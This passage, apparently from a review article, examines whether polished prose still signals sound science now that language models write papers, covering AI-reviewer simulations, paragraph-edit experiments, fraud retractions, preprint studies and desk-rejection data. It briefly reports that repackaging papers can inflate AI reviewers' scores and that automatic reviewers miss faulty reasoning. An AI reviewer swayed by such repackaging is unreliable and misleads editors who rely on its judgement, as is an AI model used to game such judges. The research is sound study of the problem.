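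The AI reviewers were probably not just noticing merit. In another part of the simulation, Li and colleagues compared the human papers with papers a model had written on the same topics, and all three reviewing models gave the AI-written ones higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. Nobody had run the experiments in the AI-written papers; the model had predicted the results, with a cap so that they wouldn't look more impressive than those in the matching human papers. Li and colleagues then took the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers most strongly favoured the AI-written paper and showed them, without naming the authors, to people with graduate training in computer science. These readers preferred the human paper in 56.7 percent of judgements and the AI-written one in 33.3 percent. Because these were the most extreme pairs, the result doesn't show how often people and AI reviewers disagree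 in general.

Polishing may also have changed the claims. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) first tried to have a model rewrite 28 whole papers without altering their claims, but none passed their checks. The rewrites changed hedges, qualifications about novelty, or the distinction between what authors had achieved and what they intended to do. If this also happened in *LLM-REVal*, some of the rise from 5.69 to 5.94 came from bolder claims.

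So the pair switched to single paragraphs. They asked GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to make paragraphs from 200 ICLR papers more convincing to reviewers while keeping every fact and the strength of every claim. Software checked that numbers, equations and citations were unchanged, and a second model checked the meaning. After these checks, 3,323 edits in 199 papers remained. One of the researchers looked at 20 of these without seeing the scores and found them all acceptable, but found errors in 13 of 30 edits on which two checking models had disagreed.

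The judges were two small language models that other researchers had trained on past papers to estimate the chance of acceptance. An edit moved their scores by an average of 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100, sometimes up and sometimes down. Adding a single space to a paper moved the scores about half as much. The two models' rankings of whole papers were similar (correlation 0.60), but their rankings of the edits were almost unrelated (0.05). Choosing the edit that a model scored highest out of five, instead of one at random, gained 1.8 points with one model and 1.3 with the other. The edit that one model scored highest had no detectable advantage with the other.

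If the predictors were responding to clarity, they should have agreed more about which edits were improvements, so much of what they responded to was probably specific to each model. This doesn't contradict the *LLM-REVal* result, because rewording 40 percent of a paper is a much bigger change than rewording one paragraph, and an AI reviewer that writes reports works differently from a predictor that outputs a probability. Yang and Wang also cite studies in which researchers raised AI reviewers' scores by repackaging papers for that purpose. Extensive or targeted rewriting can therefore affect how AI systems rate a paper, though a single honest rewrite doesn't seem to have much effect.

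### Bias, or a better view of the research?

The economists may have given higher ratings because the edited introductions were easier to read, which has nothing to do with the research, or because the editing helped them find, in four and a half minutes, a contribution that the student had buried. Either way, the premise that readers can judge findings regardless of the wording is false for quick judgements. But giving every author a good AI editor will help journals choose better papers only if editing makes a paper's merit easier to see.

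The editing gives some support to the idea that better prose helps experts see the merit of the science. The editors made sure that each abstract contained the question, method and findings, and the writing experts thought the key message was much easier to find in the edited papers. Oppenheimer's font experiment suggests otherwise, because a clearer font can't reveal merit in an argument, but it was a small study of students.

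The economists may have been right to rate the clearer papers higher. They were rating the quality of the paper, and Feld and colleagues consider writing part of that quality. A conference organiser who wants talks that people can follow has reason to prefer the clearer paper. To find out whether prose distorts judgements of soundness, the experimenters would have to ask about soundness separately.

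Giving the economists more time would be an improvement, since 4.5 minutes is closer to a quick look by a conference committee or journal editor than to a full referee report. But it wouldn't settle which reading is right, because both predict a smaller effect after two hours than after five minutes. A first impression should fade as a reader works through the methods, and the advantage of a clear introduction should fade too, because a patient reader can eventually find the contribution in a badly written paper.

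Planted errors would separate them. The experimenters would take sound papers and make a second version of each with a serious flaw, such as a regression that controls for something the treatment itself changed. Editors who didn't know about the flaws would then edit half of the copies. The rates below are invented, to show what each reading predicts:

| Reviewers who would accept | Original prose | Edited, if clarity reveals quality | Edited, if ease creates a bias |
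|---|---|---|---|
| Sound version | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Version with the planted error | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The sound papers gain ten points in both cases, so only the flawed papers can distinguish the two readings. Clear prose should make a bad regression easier to spot, whereas a bias should help the flawed paper as much as the sound one. *Writing Matters* has no equivalent of the second row, because nobody established which of the students' papers were sound. The experimenters would also need to keep the authors' hedges in the edited versions, or they could mistake the effect of bolder claims for the effect of better prose.

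Yang and Wang tried something like this on AI judges. They deleted paragraphs reporting a result that supported one of a paper's main claims, and compared this with deleting a similar amount of background text. Neither judge's scores showed a detectable difference, but many of the deletions also left the paper incoherent, and the margins of error were wide enough to hide a modest response. Yang and Wang cite a 2026 paper by Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych, which concluded that automatic reviewers don't notice faulty reasoning in research papers.

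A planted-error experiment with human experts would need many of them and much of their time. It would have to compare how much editing helps sound papers with how much it helps flawed ones, and measuring the difference between those two effects as precisely as a single effect takes about four times as many ratings. The economics experiment used 300 ratings to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so a planted-error version would need around 1,200, or 120 economists reading ten papers each. Feld and colleagues emailed 167 economists to recruit 30, for a task that took most of them under an hour. At that rate, the experimenters would have to email nearly 670 and ask them for much more time.

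## Did good prose ever indicate good science, and does it now?

The economists who gave edited papers higher marks may have been reasoning sensibly. If careful researchers usually write better than careless ones, a reader with five minutes and no way to check the data is right to favour the clearer paper. That reasoning fails once careless researchers can write just as well.

Good prose is evidence of good science when it is harder for careless authors to produce than for careful ones. A team with full records can describe its procedure in an afternoon, while a team that lost track of which samples it excluded has to reconstruct the procedure or invent one. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, calls the academic paper a "proof of work" because reviewers took a polished manuscript as evidence of months of effort and clear prose as evidence of clear thought. Achim (2026), in *The Verification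 Bottleneck*, builds similar reasoning into a mathematical model of peer review. In the model, researchers know how good they are and editors don't, so output that is hard to produce helps editors distinguish stronger researchers from weaker ones. When output becomes easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, 300 of them sound and 700 weak. An editor who ignores the prose and picks a paper at random has a 30 percent chance of getting a sound one.

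| Illustrative case | Sound papers with good prose | Weak papers with good prose | Chance that a well-written paper is sound | Chance that a badly written paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prose takes effort | 240 of 300 (80%) | 210 of 700 (30%) | 53% | 11% |
| Nearly everyone has a model | 285 of 300 (95%) | 630 of 700 (90%) | 31% | 18% |
| Weak papers get more polish | 255 of 300 (85%) | 665 of 700 (95%) | 28% | 56% |

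When good prose takes effort, 240 of the 450 well-written papers are sound, so an editor who prefers them does much better than chance. When nearly everyone has a language model, the average submission reads better, but only 285 of the 915 well-written papers are sound, so preferring them is barely better than picking at random. As *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) puts it, "a pass mark everyone can obtain separates no one". Bad prose still suggests weak science, but only 85 papers have it.

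If weak papers get more polish than sound ones, good prose is slight evidence against a paper, and the 80 badly written submissions are more likely to be sound than the rest. This could happen if careful researchers mostly write their own prose while people who produce papers in bulk use a model to polish everything.

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, show that reviewers trying to predict quality may have reason to give polished prose as much weight as before, or more, even when it is easy to produce. In their model, the authors who are best at research may also be best at presenting it, so polish remains a clue to ability among genuine authors. But easy polish also draws authors' effort away from the research, so a way of reviewing that did no harm when polish was hard to produce can start to do harm without any reviewer changing their behaviour. And if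 worthless submissions are more polished than genuine ones, reviewers who reward polish will endorse more of the worthless ones. These results hold in a simplified model, and whether rewarding polish now does harm at real journals depends on what authors and reviewers actually do.

### Fraud in decent English

Kostakos thinks it was harmless to judge papers by their prose when writing well was hard. But some fraudulent papers were already decently written. Paper mills are businesses that sell fake papers to researchers who need publications. *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills* reports that the English in such papers was generally decent and passed the journal's language check. The emails that came with them were in extremely poor English, which suggests that the mills kept their best writers for the papers.

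In 2016 David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock, who had earlier analysed Stapel's papers, compared nearly 250 papers retracted for fraud with 250 genuine ones. The fraudulent papers were harder to read and used more jargon. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) repeated the comparison with 800 papers retracted for fraud and 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years, published between 2013 and 2025. The fraudulent papers again had more jargon and more abstract wording, but this time they were easier to read on the Flesch formula, by about a third of a standard deviation. Treating readable prose as a sign of honesty would therefore have been right on average in the 2016 sample but wrong in the 2026 one.

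Markowitz found that adjectives were a better clue. Fraudulent papers had fewer of them, and this difference accounted for 86 percent of the link between fraud and his overall measure of obscure writing. His explanation is that people who didn't run an experiment have fewer details to describe. Detail is a good candidate for a signal because dishonest authors have to make up what honest authors already know. But a language model can now make up plausible details in seconds.

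No wording clue was reliable enough to judge a single paper by. Markowitz's model with over 100 measures of word use caught 75.1 percent of the fraudulent papers and cleared 68.0 percent of the others. If one paper in 100 were fraudulent, only about one in 43 of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent. The comparison also covers only frauds that somebody caught. If good writing helps some fraudsters escape notice, their papers are missing from the fraudulent group, and a few may be among the 800 "genuine" ones.

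### Two million preprints

The best-known evidence on how AI has affected prose as a signal of scientific quality comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

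To detect AI use, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, using 2,000 per archive for each month from January to October 2022. They used the differences in wording to estimate what share of the sentences in each later abstract a model had modified, much as Liang and colleagues had done for whole fields. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if its abstract was posted after December 2022 and had an estimate above 10 percent. They chose this threshold because abstracts above it became more common after 2022, and those below it became rarer.

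Abstracts are short, so an estimate for a single one is uncertain. The scores correlated at 0.64 with those from GPTZero, a commercial detector. The method also misses authors who used a model only in other sections or heavily edited its output.

The team then followed 168,553 researchers and compared monthly output between those who started using AI and those who apparently didn't. They left out the core AI fields, which were growing fast anyway. They estimated each author's language background from their name and the country of their institution.

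| Rise in preprints after first detected AI use | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

The article's text gives 43.0 percent for the Asian-institution group on arXiv, but its figure gives that number for everyone with an East Asian name. The rise on arXiv was about 0.8 preprints a year for authors who had averaged 2.4. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI helps most where writing in English is hardest.

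Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that this design would show a rise in output even if AI had no effect. The original team dated an author's adoption of AI to the first month in which the detector flagged one of their abstracts. If the detector flags one abstract in ten at random, an author who posts one preprint in a month has a 10 percent chance of becoming an "adopter" that month, while an author who posts three has a 27 percent chance, so adoption tends to fall in busy months. The month just before adoption contains no flagged paper by definition, so it tends to have fewer papers than usual, and the team's month-by-month analysis measured later output against that month. If the number of papers per month varies at random, following a Poisson distribution, and the detector flags 20 percent of them at random,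 output appears to rise by 25 percent when nothing has changed.

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the detector with rules that couldn't detect AI. Treating every abstract with the word "data", "paper" or "find" as AI-assisted gave an average effect of 0.37 on the model's scale, against 0.36 with the real detector. Flagging abstracts at random gave 0.30. The real detector gave 0.11 even for January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

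The critics argue that this kind of rise is not evidence that AI increases output, though they don't claim that AI leaves output unchanged. Their criticism also weakens the comparison by language background, because the false rise grows with the share of papers flagged. A group that uses AI more would show a bigger rise even if AI didn't make anyone faster.

### Complex abstracts with and without AI

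This criticism doesn't affect the second half of the study, which doesn't depend on when anybody adopted AI. Kusumegi and colleagues measured each abstract's writing complexity by reversing the sign of its Flesch score. They used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for scientific quality.

AI-assisted abstracts were more complex on all three archives. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they were written without AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted.

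The team repeated the test on 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a conference that publishes its referee reports even for rejected papers. This time they measured quality by the scores in some 28,000 reports instead of by publication. More complex writing was associated with higher scores for papers written without AI help, but with lower scores for AI-assisted papers. They conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions" and that a traditional guide to quality is rapidly becoming less reliable.

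The reversal is much smaller than this wording suggests. The supplement to Kusumegi and colleagues' paper gives the strength of each relationship, so we can calculate what happens when an abstract becomes 20 Flesch points harder to read, for instance from 40 to 20. For preprints, the table starts from a paper with a 50 percent chance of publication.

| Effect of an abstract 20 points harder | Without AI help | AI-assisted |
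|---|---|---|
| arXiv, no adjustment | +2 points | −4.5 points |
| arXiv, adjusted for month and field | +1 point | −1 point |
| bioRxiv, adjusted | +1 point | −1 point |
| SSRN, adjusted | +3 points | −1.5 points |
| ICLR referee score (1 to 10) | +0.10 | −0.06 |

The figures are approximate because the supplement rounds its coefficients. The gap between the two groups is statistically reliable in every row. The downward slope for AI-assisted papers after adjustment is less certain, particularly on bioRxiv and SSRN, where the slopes are hardly bigger than their margins of error. The safer reading is that complexity goes with slightly better outcomes in papers without AI help, and with no better, perhaps slightly worse, outcomes in AI-assisted ones.

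Even among papers without AI help, the signal was very weak. In the real data, a large difference in complexity changes the chance of publication by a few percentage points at most, whereas a well-written paper in the invented journal was almost five times as likely to be sound as a badly written one. The papers without AI help come from the same years as the AI-assisted ones, and Kusumegi and colleagues did not run the publication test on papers from before ChatGPT. The claim that a once useful signal has eroded therefore assumes that complexity was related to publication in 2019 as it is in unflagged papers from 2023.

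### Long words and clear writing

Researchers disagree about whether a low Flesch score, which indicates text that is hard to read, is good or bad. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, studied 709,577 abstracts from 1881 to 2015, found that they had become steadily harder to read, and regarded this as a threat to reproducibility. A study of submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* also treats harder text as worse writing. Kusumegi and colleagues instead associate harder text with merit, at least when people write it. Their own version of the article cites *Writing Matters* in support, but in that experiment the editors made the introductions slightly simpler and the economists' ratings went up.

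Ophthalmology abstracts have become harder to read since ChatGPT's release. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* covers 198,201 abstracts from 67 journals. Flesch readability scores had risen slowly from 2000, but after October 2023 they fell by about 0.22 points a month. The spread of scores also widened sharply, as would be expected if only some authors had started using a model.

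These abstracts are not necessarily less clear. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) used six language models to rate the readability of abstracts from NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, from 1987 to 2024. Readability declined over the long run on every classical formula, but the models' ratings stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then rose. The models may rate text higher when it resembles their own. But human specialists also found GPT-3.5's more complex rewrites easier to understand, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

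Complexity may also reflect something different in the AI-assisted group. Kusumegi and colleagues split the Flesch score into its parts and found that the reversal came mainly from word length and was much weaker for sentence length. They found the same reversal for promotional language, which made up 1.64 percent of the words in AI-assisted arXiv abstracts and 0.97 percent in the others. It also appeared for present participial clauses, as in "we test three drugs, highlighting the need for caution", which were about twice as common in AI-assisted arXiv abstracts.

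These are all habits of language models, so the AI-assisted abstracts with the most long words and promotional phrases are probably the ones in which the model did the most writing. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of US federal research grants, used the same reversed Flesch score and found that the writing becomes more complex as the estimated share of AI text rises, in both proposals and funded awards.

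If so, the reversal could mean that papers do worse when authors leave more of the writing to the model. That would not show that careful human prose has stopped being a useful signal, and it would be consistent with light polishing doing no harm. Kusumegi and colleagues could test this explanation by comparing abstracts with the same estimated share of AI text and seeing whether complexity still matters.

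### Reviewers are not an independent measure

Editors and reviewers decide what to publish partly in response to the prose. Reviewers in 2023 who recognised and disliked ChatGPT's style could have marked down sound papers, which would produce the same reversal with no difference in the science. The ICLR scores have the same problem, because reviewers gave them after reading the prose. A better test would compare prose with something reviewers didn't decide, such as whether other laboratories could repeat the result.

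The reversal is in tension with the claim that AI language disguises weak science. If the disguise had worked well, reviewers would have accepted these papers, and complex AI-assisted abstracts would have done as well as complex human ones. The reversal suggests that reviewers mostly weren't fooled, either because they saw through the prose or because they distrusted it. Any weak papers that reviewers accepted because of the prose would count as successes in this data, so the study may understate the problem.

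Timing also complicates the comparison. A preprint posted in May 2024 had about a month to be reviewed and published, and journals in some fields take years. Because AI use grew throughout the period, AI-assisted papers were newer on average and had less time. Adjusting for month and field reduced the difference between the two groups on arXiv by about two-thirds, which suggests that much of it came from when and where people posted. The ICLR check is more convincing here because reviewers scored every paper in the same round.

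The study can't show cause and effect, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers choose whether to use AI. Those who used it in 2023 may have had less time, less experience or less help from colleagues, and any of these could produce both a complex AI-assisted abstract and a weaker paper. The team compared authors with Asian and white names, but only to show that AI-assisted abstracts were more complex in both groups, and didn't report whether the reversal held in each.

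The evidence from published papers is more favourable to AI-assisted work. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, classified 69,209 health informatics articles. The AI-assisted ones appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Over equal periods after publication, they were not consistently cited more or less than the others. But the sample includes only published articles, so it leaves out any weak AI-assisted manuscripts that journals rejected. Feng and colleagues also compared AI-assisted papers with other papers, which doesn't test whether complex prose goes with worse outcomes among the AI-assisted ones.

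The preprints in the *Science* study also date from before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reversal partly reflects how GPT-3.5 wrote and how reviewers reacted to its prose in 2023. Current models can write plainly when asked, so a weak paper in 2026 is less likely to have the long words and promotional phrases that went with rejection then. If so, the present is probably closer to the invented journal, where nearly everyone has a model and an editor can learn almost nothing from the prose, than to a lasting reversal.

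### Famous names

Editors who can't learn much from the prose still have to decide which papers deserve a reviewer's time. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on status, such as the authors' reputations and institutions. This would work against the people who may have gained most from AI writing help. A researcher in Dhaka whose English no longer counts against her could be rejected because the editor has never heard of her university.

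The status of the authors' department could be a fairly accurate signal and still do a lot of damage. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 submissions come from famous departments and half of them are sound, while a quarter of the other 800 are sound. If an editor sends out only the papers from famous departments, 50 percent of them will be sound, nearly as good as the 53 percent that selecting by prose once gave. But the editor will have rejected 200 of the 300 sound papers unread. Selecting by prose, when good prose took effort, would have rejected only 60. Double-anonymised review doesn't fully prevent this, because editors usually know who the authors are when they make desk rejections, and reviewers can often find the preprint online.

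Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI "reviewer agents" could check methods and verify claims instead, but they leave open whether this would keep attention on the substance. In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, AI reviewers gave the same paper higher scores after a model reworded it, so an editor who uses a model for the first reading may still be selecting partly on prose.

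## Do papers with AI-written prose contain weaker science?

An editor might learn something from how much of a paper a model wrote, even if they can learn little from how well it reads. Researchers have compared AI-text scores with outcomes for tens of thousands of submissions, and the papers with the most AI text generally do worst. It is harder to say why, because a heavily AI-written paper may fail for reasons unrelated to the writing.

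### 6,957 submissions to one management journal

Studies of published papers leave out the submissions that editors rejected. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) could include them in *More Versus Better* because all four edit the journal they studied, *Organization Science*. They examined its 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to score each abstract from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated), and the company gave them research credits and technical support. Nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT's release scored low, as expected.

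Submissions were 42 percent higher in January 2024–November 2025 than in January 2022–November 2023. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the rise since its release may be larger. Submissions with little or no AI text fell over the same years, which suggests that many authors who would have submitted anyway switched to writing with AI. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI writing.

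The abstracts also became harder to read. The average Flesch score in January 2026 was 1.28 standard deviations below that of January 2021. Gartenberg and colleagues call this a decline in writing quality, though nearly all the reviewers of their report questioned whether such formulas measure it. On other measures the AI-heavy abstracts looked better, with less passive voice and more specific details such as numbers. The outcomes after ChatGPT's release were as follows:

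| Pangram score of the abstract | 0–15% | 15–30% | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Desk-rejected | 43.7% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| Sent to reviewers | 1,550 | 471 | 310 | 144 |
| Rejected after review | 1,124 | 312 | 222 | 83 |
| Invited to revise | 329 (11.9% of submissions) | 101 (13.1%) | 40 (5.6%) | 15 (3.2%) |
| Neither outcome reported | 97 | 58 | 48 | 46 |

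Papers scoring between 15 and 30 percent did about as well as those below 15 percent, but papers above 30 percent did worse. In the report's table, the desk rejection rate is 62 percent above the 30 percent threshold and 43 percent below it, a gap of 19 points. The report describes the gap as nearly 30 points, which fits only the papers scoring over 70 percent.

The 46 papers with neither outcome make up almost a third of the most AI-heavy papers that reached reviewers, compared with 6 percent of the papers with the least AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues don't explain the missing outcomes. Most of the 46 were probably still under review, since heavily AI-written submissions became common late in the period and refereeing takes months, though some authors may have withdrawn. Including these papers in the total makes the AI-heavy group appear to do best after review, with only 57.6 percent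 rejected. Among papers with a known decision, reviewers and editors rejected 85 percent of the AI-heavy group and 77 percent of the group with the least AI text.

If the pending papers fare like those already decided, the share invited to revise will rise from 3.2 to about 4.7 percent for AI-heavy papers and from 11.9 to about 12.7 percent for the group with the least AI text, so the difference will remain. Most of it arises when editors decide which papers to send to reviewers. They sent out 30 percent of the AI-heavy papers, compared with 56 percent of those with little AI text.

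An abstract's AI score is an imperfect guide to the whole paper. Gartenberg and colleagues checked 230 full manuscripts and found that those with abstracts scoring over 70 percent usually had heavy AI use throughout, including in the methods and results. But papers with low-scoring abstracts often had a good deal of AI text elsewhere. Some heavily AI-written papers are therefore counted in the low group, which would make the measured gap between the groups smaller than the real one.

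### Two papers by the same author

Gartenberg and colleagues then used regression to estimate how AI scores related to desk rejection while holding readability and the quarter of submission constant. A paper with a score of 1 was 27 percentage points more likely to be desk rejected than one with a score of 0. The gap fell to 19 points once they also controlled for whether all the authors worked in countries where English is not the main language, so where the authors worked accounted for almost a third of the apparent AI penalty. Teams based entirely in those countries were about 32 points more likely to be desk rejected than other teams with the same AI score.

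The most important check compares papers by the same author, some with a lot of AI text and some with little. This removes the effect of anything that stays the same about the author, such as training, ability or university. The effect of AI text on editors' decisions was then no longer statistically significant, but an author's harder-to-read papers still did worse than the same author's easier ones.

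An invented example shows how a large gap can disappear in this way. Suppose editors desk-reject 40 percent of papers by experienced authors and 70 percent of papers by inexperienced ones, and using AI changes neither rate. Experienced authors write 20 percent of their papers with AI, and inexperienced authors write 80 percent of theirs with it. If each group submits 100 papers, editors will desk-reject 64 percent of the AI-written papers and 46 percent of the others. That gap looks like an effect of AI, but it would disappear if we compared each author's AI-written papers with the same author's other papers.

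This suggests that much of the gap at *Organization Science* reflects who uses AI heavily. According to Gartenberg and colleagues, teams from institutions outside English-speaking countries and newcomers to the field are most likely to write with AI, and these authors have other disadvantages, such as less familiarity with the journal's expectations.

The check doesn't prove that AI use has no effect on a paper's quality, because a real effect can fail to reach significance when the comparison includes too few authors. Only authors with at least two papers whose AI scores differ contribute to it. The 6,957 submissions had 11,887 authors, so if the average paper had three, the average author appeared on fewer than two submissions. Readability varied throughout the five years while heavy AI use began only in 2023, so the check was probably better at detecting the effect of readability.

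Gartenberg and colleagues point to two other complications. Authors may turn to AI for their weaker papers, which would make AI look harmful even in comparisons between papers by the same person. That bias would work against the result they found, so it can't explain the result. A more serious problem is that editors may judge partly by the authors' names. An editor who trusts a well-known professor might treat her careful 2021 paper and her hasty AI-written 2025 paper alike, and the comparison would miss a real fall in quality.

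The remaining effect of readability is too small to support the idea that AI prose gets papers rejected. In comparisons between different authors, abstracts one standard deviation harder to read had a desk-rejection rate only two or three points higher. The most AI-heavy abstracts were about 1.3 standard deviations harder to read than those with little AI text, which would account for three or four points of the 26-point gap in desk-rejection rates between the two groups.

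### Drafting, not polishing

A high Pangram score probably means that a model drafted the text. The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track, which allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, tested Pangram before enforcing the rule (NeurIPS, 2026). They took ten passages of about 100 words from papers published in 2022 and had GPT-5.5 alter them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages that GPT-5.5 had proofread, polished, reorganised or translated, but it did flag those drafted from a one-sentence plan or a topic. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20 percent or less.

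Ten passages is a small test. *Organization Science* also used an earlier version of Pangram that gives partial scores, so polishing may have moved some abstracts into the middle bands. Still, the journal's editors used AI to outline and rephrase parts of their own report, then revised it heavily by hand, and it scored 8.8 percent. Many papers with polished or translated prose are probably in the groups that did well.

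This also limits the report's evidence on fairness. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI isn't reducing the disadvantage faced by authors outside English-speaking countries, because those authors fared no better with editors when they used more of it. The estimate has a margin of error of nearly nine points either way. More importantly, an ecologist in Kathmandu who writes her own paper and has a model correct the English would probably count as a low-AI author, so the report can't show whether the correction helped her.

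### Lower scores at ICLR

Outsiders can repeat the exercise at ICLR because its referee reports are public. Pangram screened all 19,490 submissions to the 2026 conference for AI text, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. Emi (2025), writing for the company in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that papers containing more AI text received lower average review scores. Pangram rated 61 percent of the papers as mostly human-written and 9 percent as more than half AI text.

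Pangram sells the detector, and Emi ends the post by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. Emi compares average scores without adjusting for subfield or the authors' experience, which is the problem the same-author check was meant to solve. Conference organisers had removed some fully AI-generated papers before Pangram collected the data, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

Other detectors give similar results. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) scored ICLR abstracts with a different tool. For the 2023 conference, whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release, accepted and non-accepted papers had almost the same average score (0.107 and 0.110), which suggests that the tool doesn't simply give weak writing high scores. Non-accepted papers scored higher in 2024 (0.282, against 0.223 for accepted papers) and in 2026 (0.441 against 0.380).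 *MELD* (2026) ranked each year's ICLR abstracts with another detector and found that the acceptance rate was roughly constant except in the most AI-like tenth, where it was lower. As at *Organization Science*, papers with moderate amounts of AI text did about as well as those with less.

Acceptance decisions for ICLR 2026 are a less reliable measure of scientific quality than review scores. ICLR flagged submissions with a high proportion of AI text to its area chairs, who recommend which papers to accept, and rejected papers with invented references outright. It also announced that it would desk-reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. A rejection could therefore reflect the conference's rules rather than weak science.

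Lower review scores might mean only that reviewers disliked the prose. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, help to answer this with ICLR data from 2024 and 2025. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if the frequency of its words suggested that a model had produced more than 15 percent of the text. These are the average scores from reviewers who seemed to have written their own reports:

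| Reviewers' score | Little AI text | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions: overall (1 to 10) | 5.12 | 4.15 |
| All submissions: soundness (1 to 4) | 2.59 | 2.23 |
| All submissions: presentation (1 to 4) | 2.61 | 2.30 |
| All submissions: contribution (1 to 4) | 2.35 | 2.04 |
| Accepted papers: overall | 6.47 | 6.48 |
| Accepted papers: soundness | 2.92 | 2.84 |

Reviewers marked the AI-assisted submissions down for soundness slightly more than for presentation. Bichler and Gopal compared reviewers' scores for the same paper at this conference. When two reviewers gave a paper equal marks for soundness and contribution, the one who scored its presentation a point higher gave it an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher. If the same relationship held between papers, the 0.31-point difference in presentation would explain roughly a ninth of the gap in overall ratings,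 and most of the gap would come from reviewers' lower opinion of the research.

The reviewers may not have judged the research separately from the text. Bichler and Gopal say that a sharper test would combine measures of AI writing with judgements of a paper's contribution that don't depend on the reviewer's recommendation.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, looked for weak reasoning directly. They paired 390 papers written entirely by AI systems with human papers on the same problem and measured six faults, such as a results table that no other section mentions, or averages reported without a single example. A score combining the six faults identified the AI paper in 85.9 percent of pairs, against 68.7 percent for the best AI-text detector they tried. Among ICLR 2026 submissions, papers with more of these faults tended to get lower marks for soundness and contribution as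 well as presentation.

The pairs are unevenly matched, because a leading venue had accepted every human paper, while the AI papers did not need to be accepted to be included. The AI papers' faults also lie partly in the write-up. When Oh and colleagues had a model revise these papers and checked every change against the experiment records, the gap to the human papers on the six measures shrank by about 70 percent, with no new experiments. A reader who correctly judges such a paper to be badly argued may therefore still not know whether its experiments were sound.

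### Published health informatics papers

The best evidence against a link between AI-written prose and weaker science comes from Feng and colleagues, who studied 69,209 published articles and found no consistent citation gap between AI-assisted papers and others. The AI-assisted articles had fewer citations in total, but they were newer, so a fair comparison counts citations over equal periods of up to 24 months after publication. They also had longer reference lists, and their first authors were more likely to work outside English-speaking countries.

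Citations measure attention, and Feng and colleagues say their results concern recognition, not intrinsic quality. A flawed paper on a fashionable topic can collect many citations in two years. Feng and colleagues also set a strict threshold for calling an article AI-assisted, so the comparison group must include some AI-assisted articles that the classifier missed, which would tend to hide any difference between the groups. An article must have appeared by about mid-2024 to have had a full 24 months to collect citations, so the longest comparison covers only the early years of AI writing.

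This result and the contrasting one from *Organization Science* can both be right. Peer review removes weak papers, and if it removes more of the AI-heavy ones, those that remain will resemble other published papers, however bad the rejected ones were. The figures from Sharma and colleagues show this pattern at one conference, where AI-assisted submissions scored almost a full point lower than the others, but the difference among accepted papers was 0.01. A researcher who had only the accepted papers would miss the gap among submissions.

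Even a sample of preprints can leave out the weakest AI-heavy papers. Oh and colleagues note that ICLR submissions with a lot of AI text are rarely on arXiv. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose went with worse outcomes for AI-assisted papers, but their main result is based on preprints, so it may also leave out some of the weakest papers.

The two studies also measure different kinds of AI help. Feng and colleagues trained their classifier on rewritten abstracts, so it should detect polishing, whereas a Pangram score above 70 percent suggests that AI drafted the text. Papers polished with AI may do as well as others while papers drafted by AI do worse, which could explain the different results even if peer review filtered out nothing.

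Some AI-heavy papers are published elsewhere after a rejection. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for papers that *Organization Science* had rejected. They found that about eight of the 412 with AI scores over 70 percent (1.9 percent) had appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8 percent of those with scores under 15 percent. None of these AI-heavy papers had appeared in a selective journal. The count is small, and many of the other papers may still be under review, but the result suggests that a study of all published papers will include some that a stricter journal rejected.

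### Three explanations for the gap

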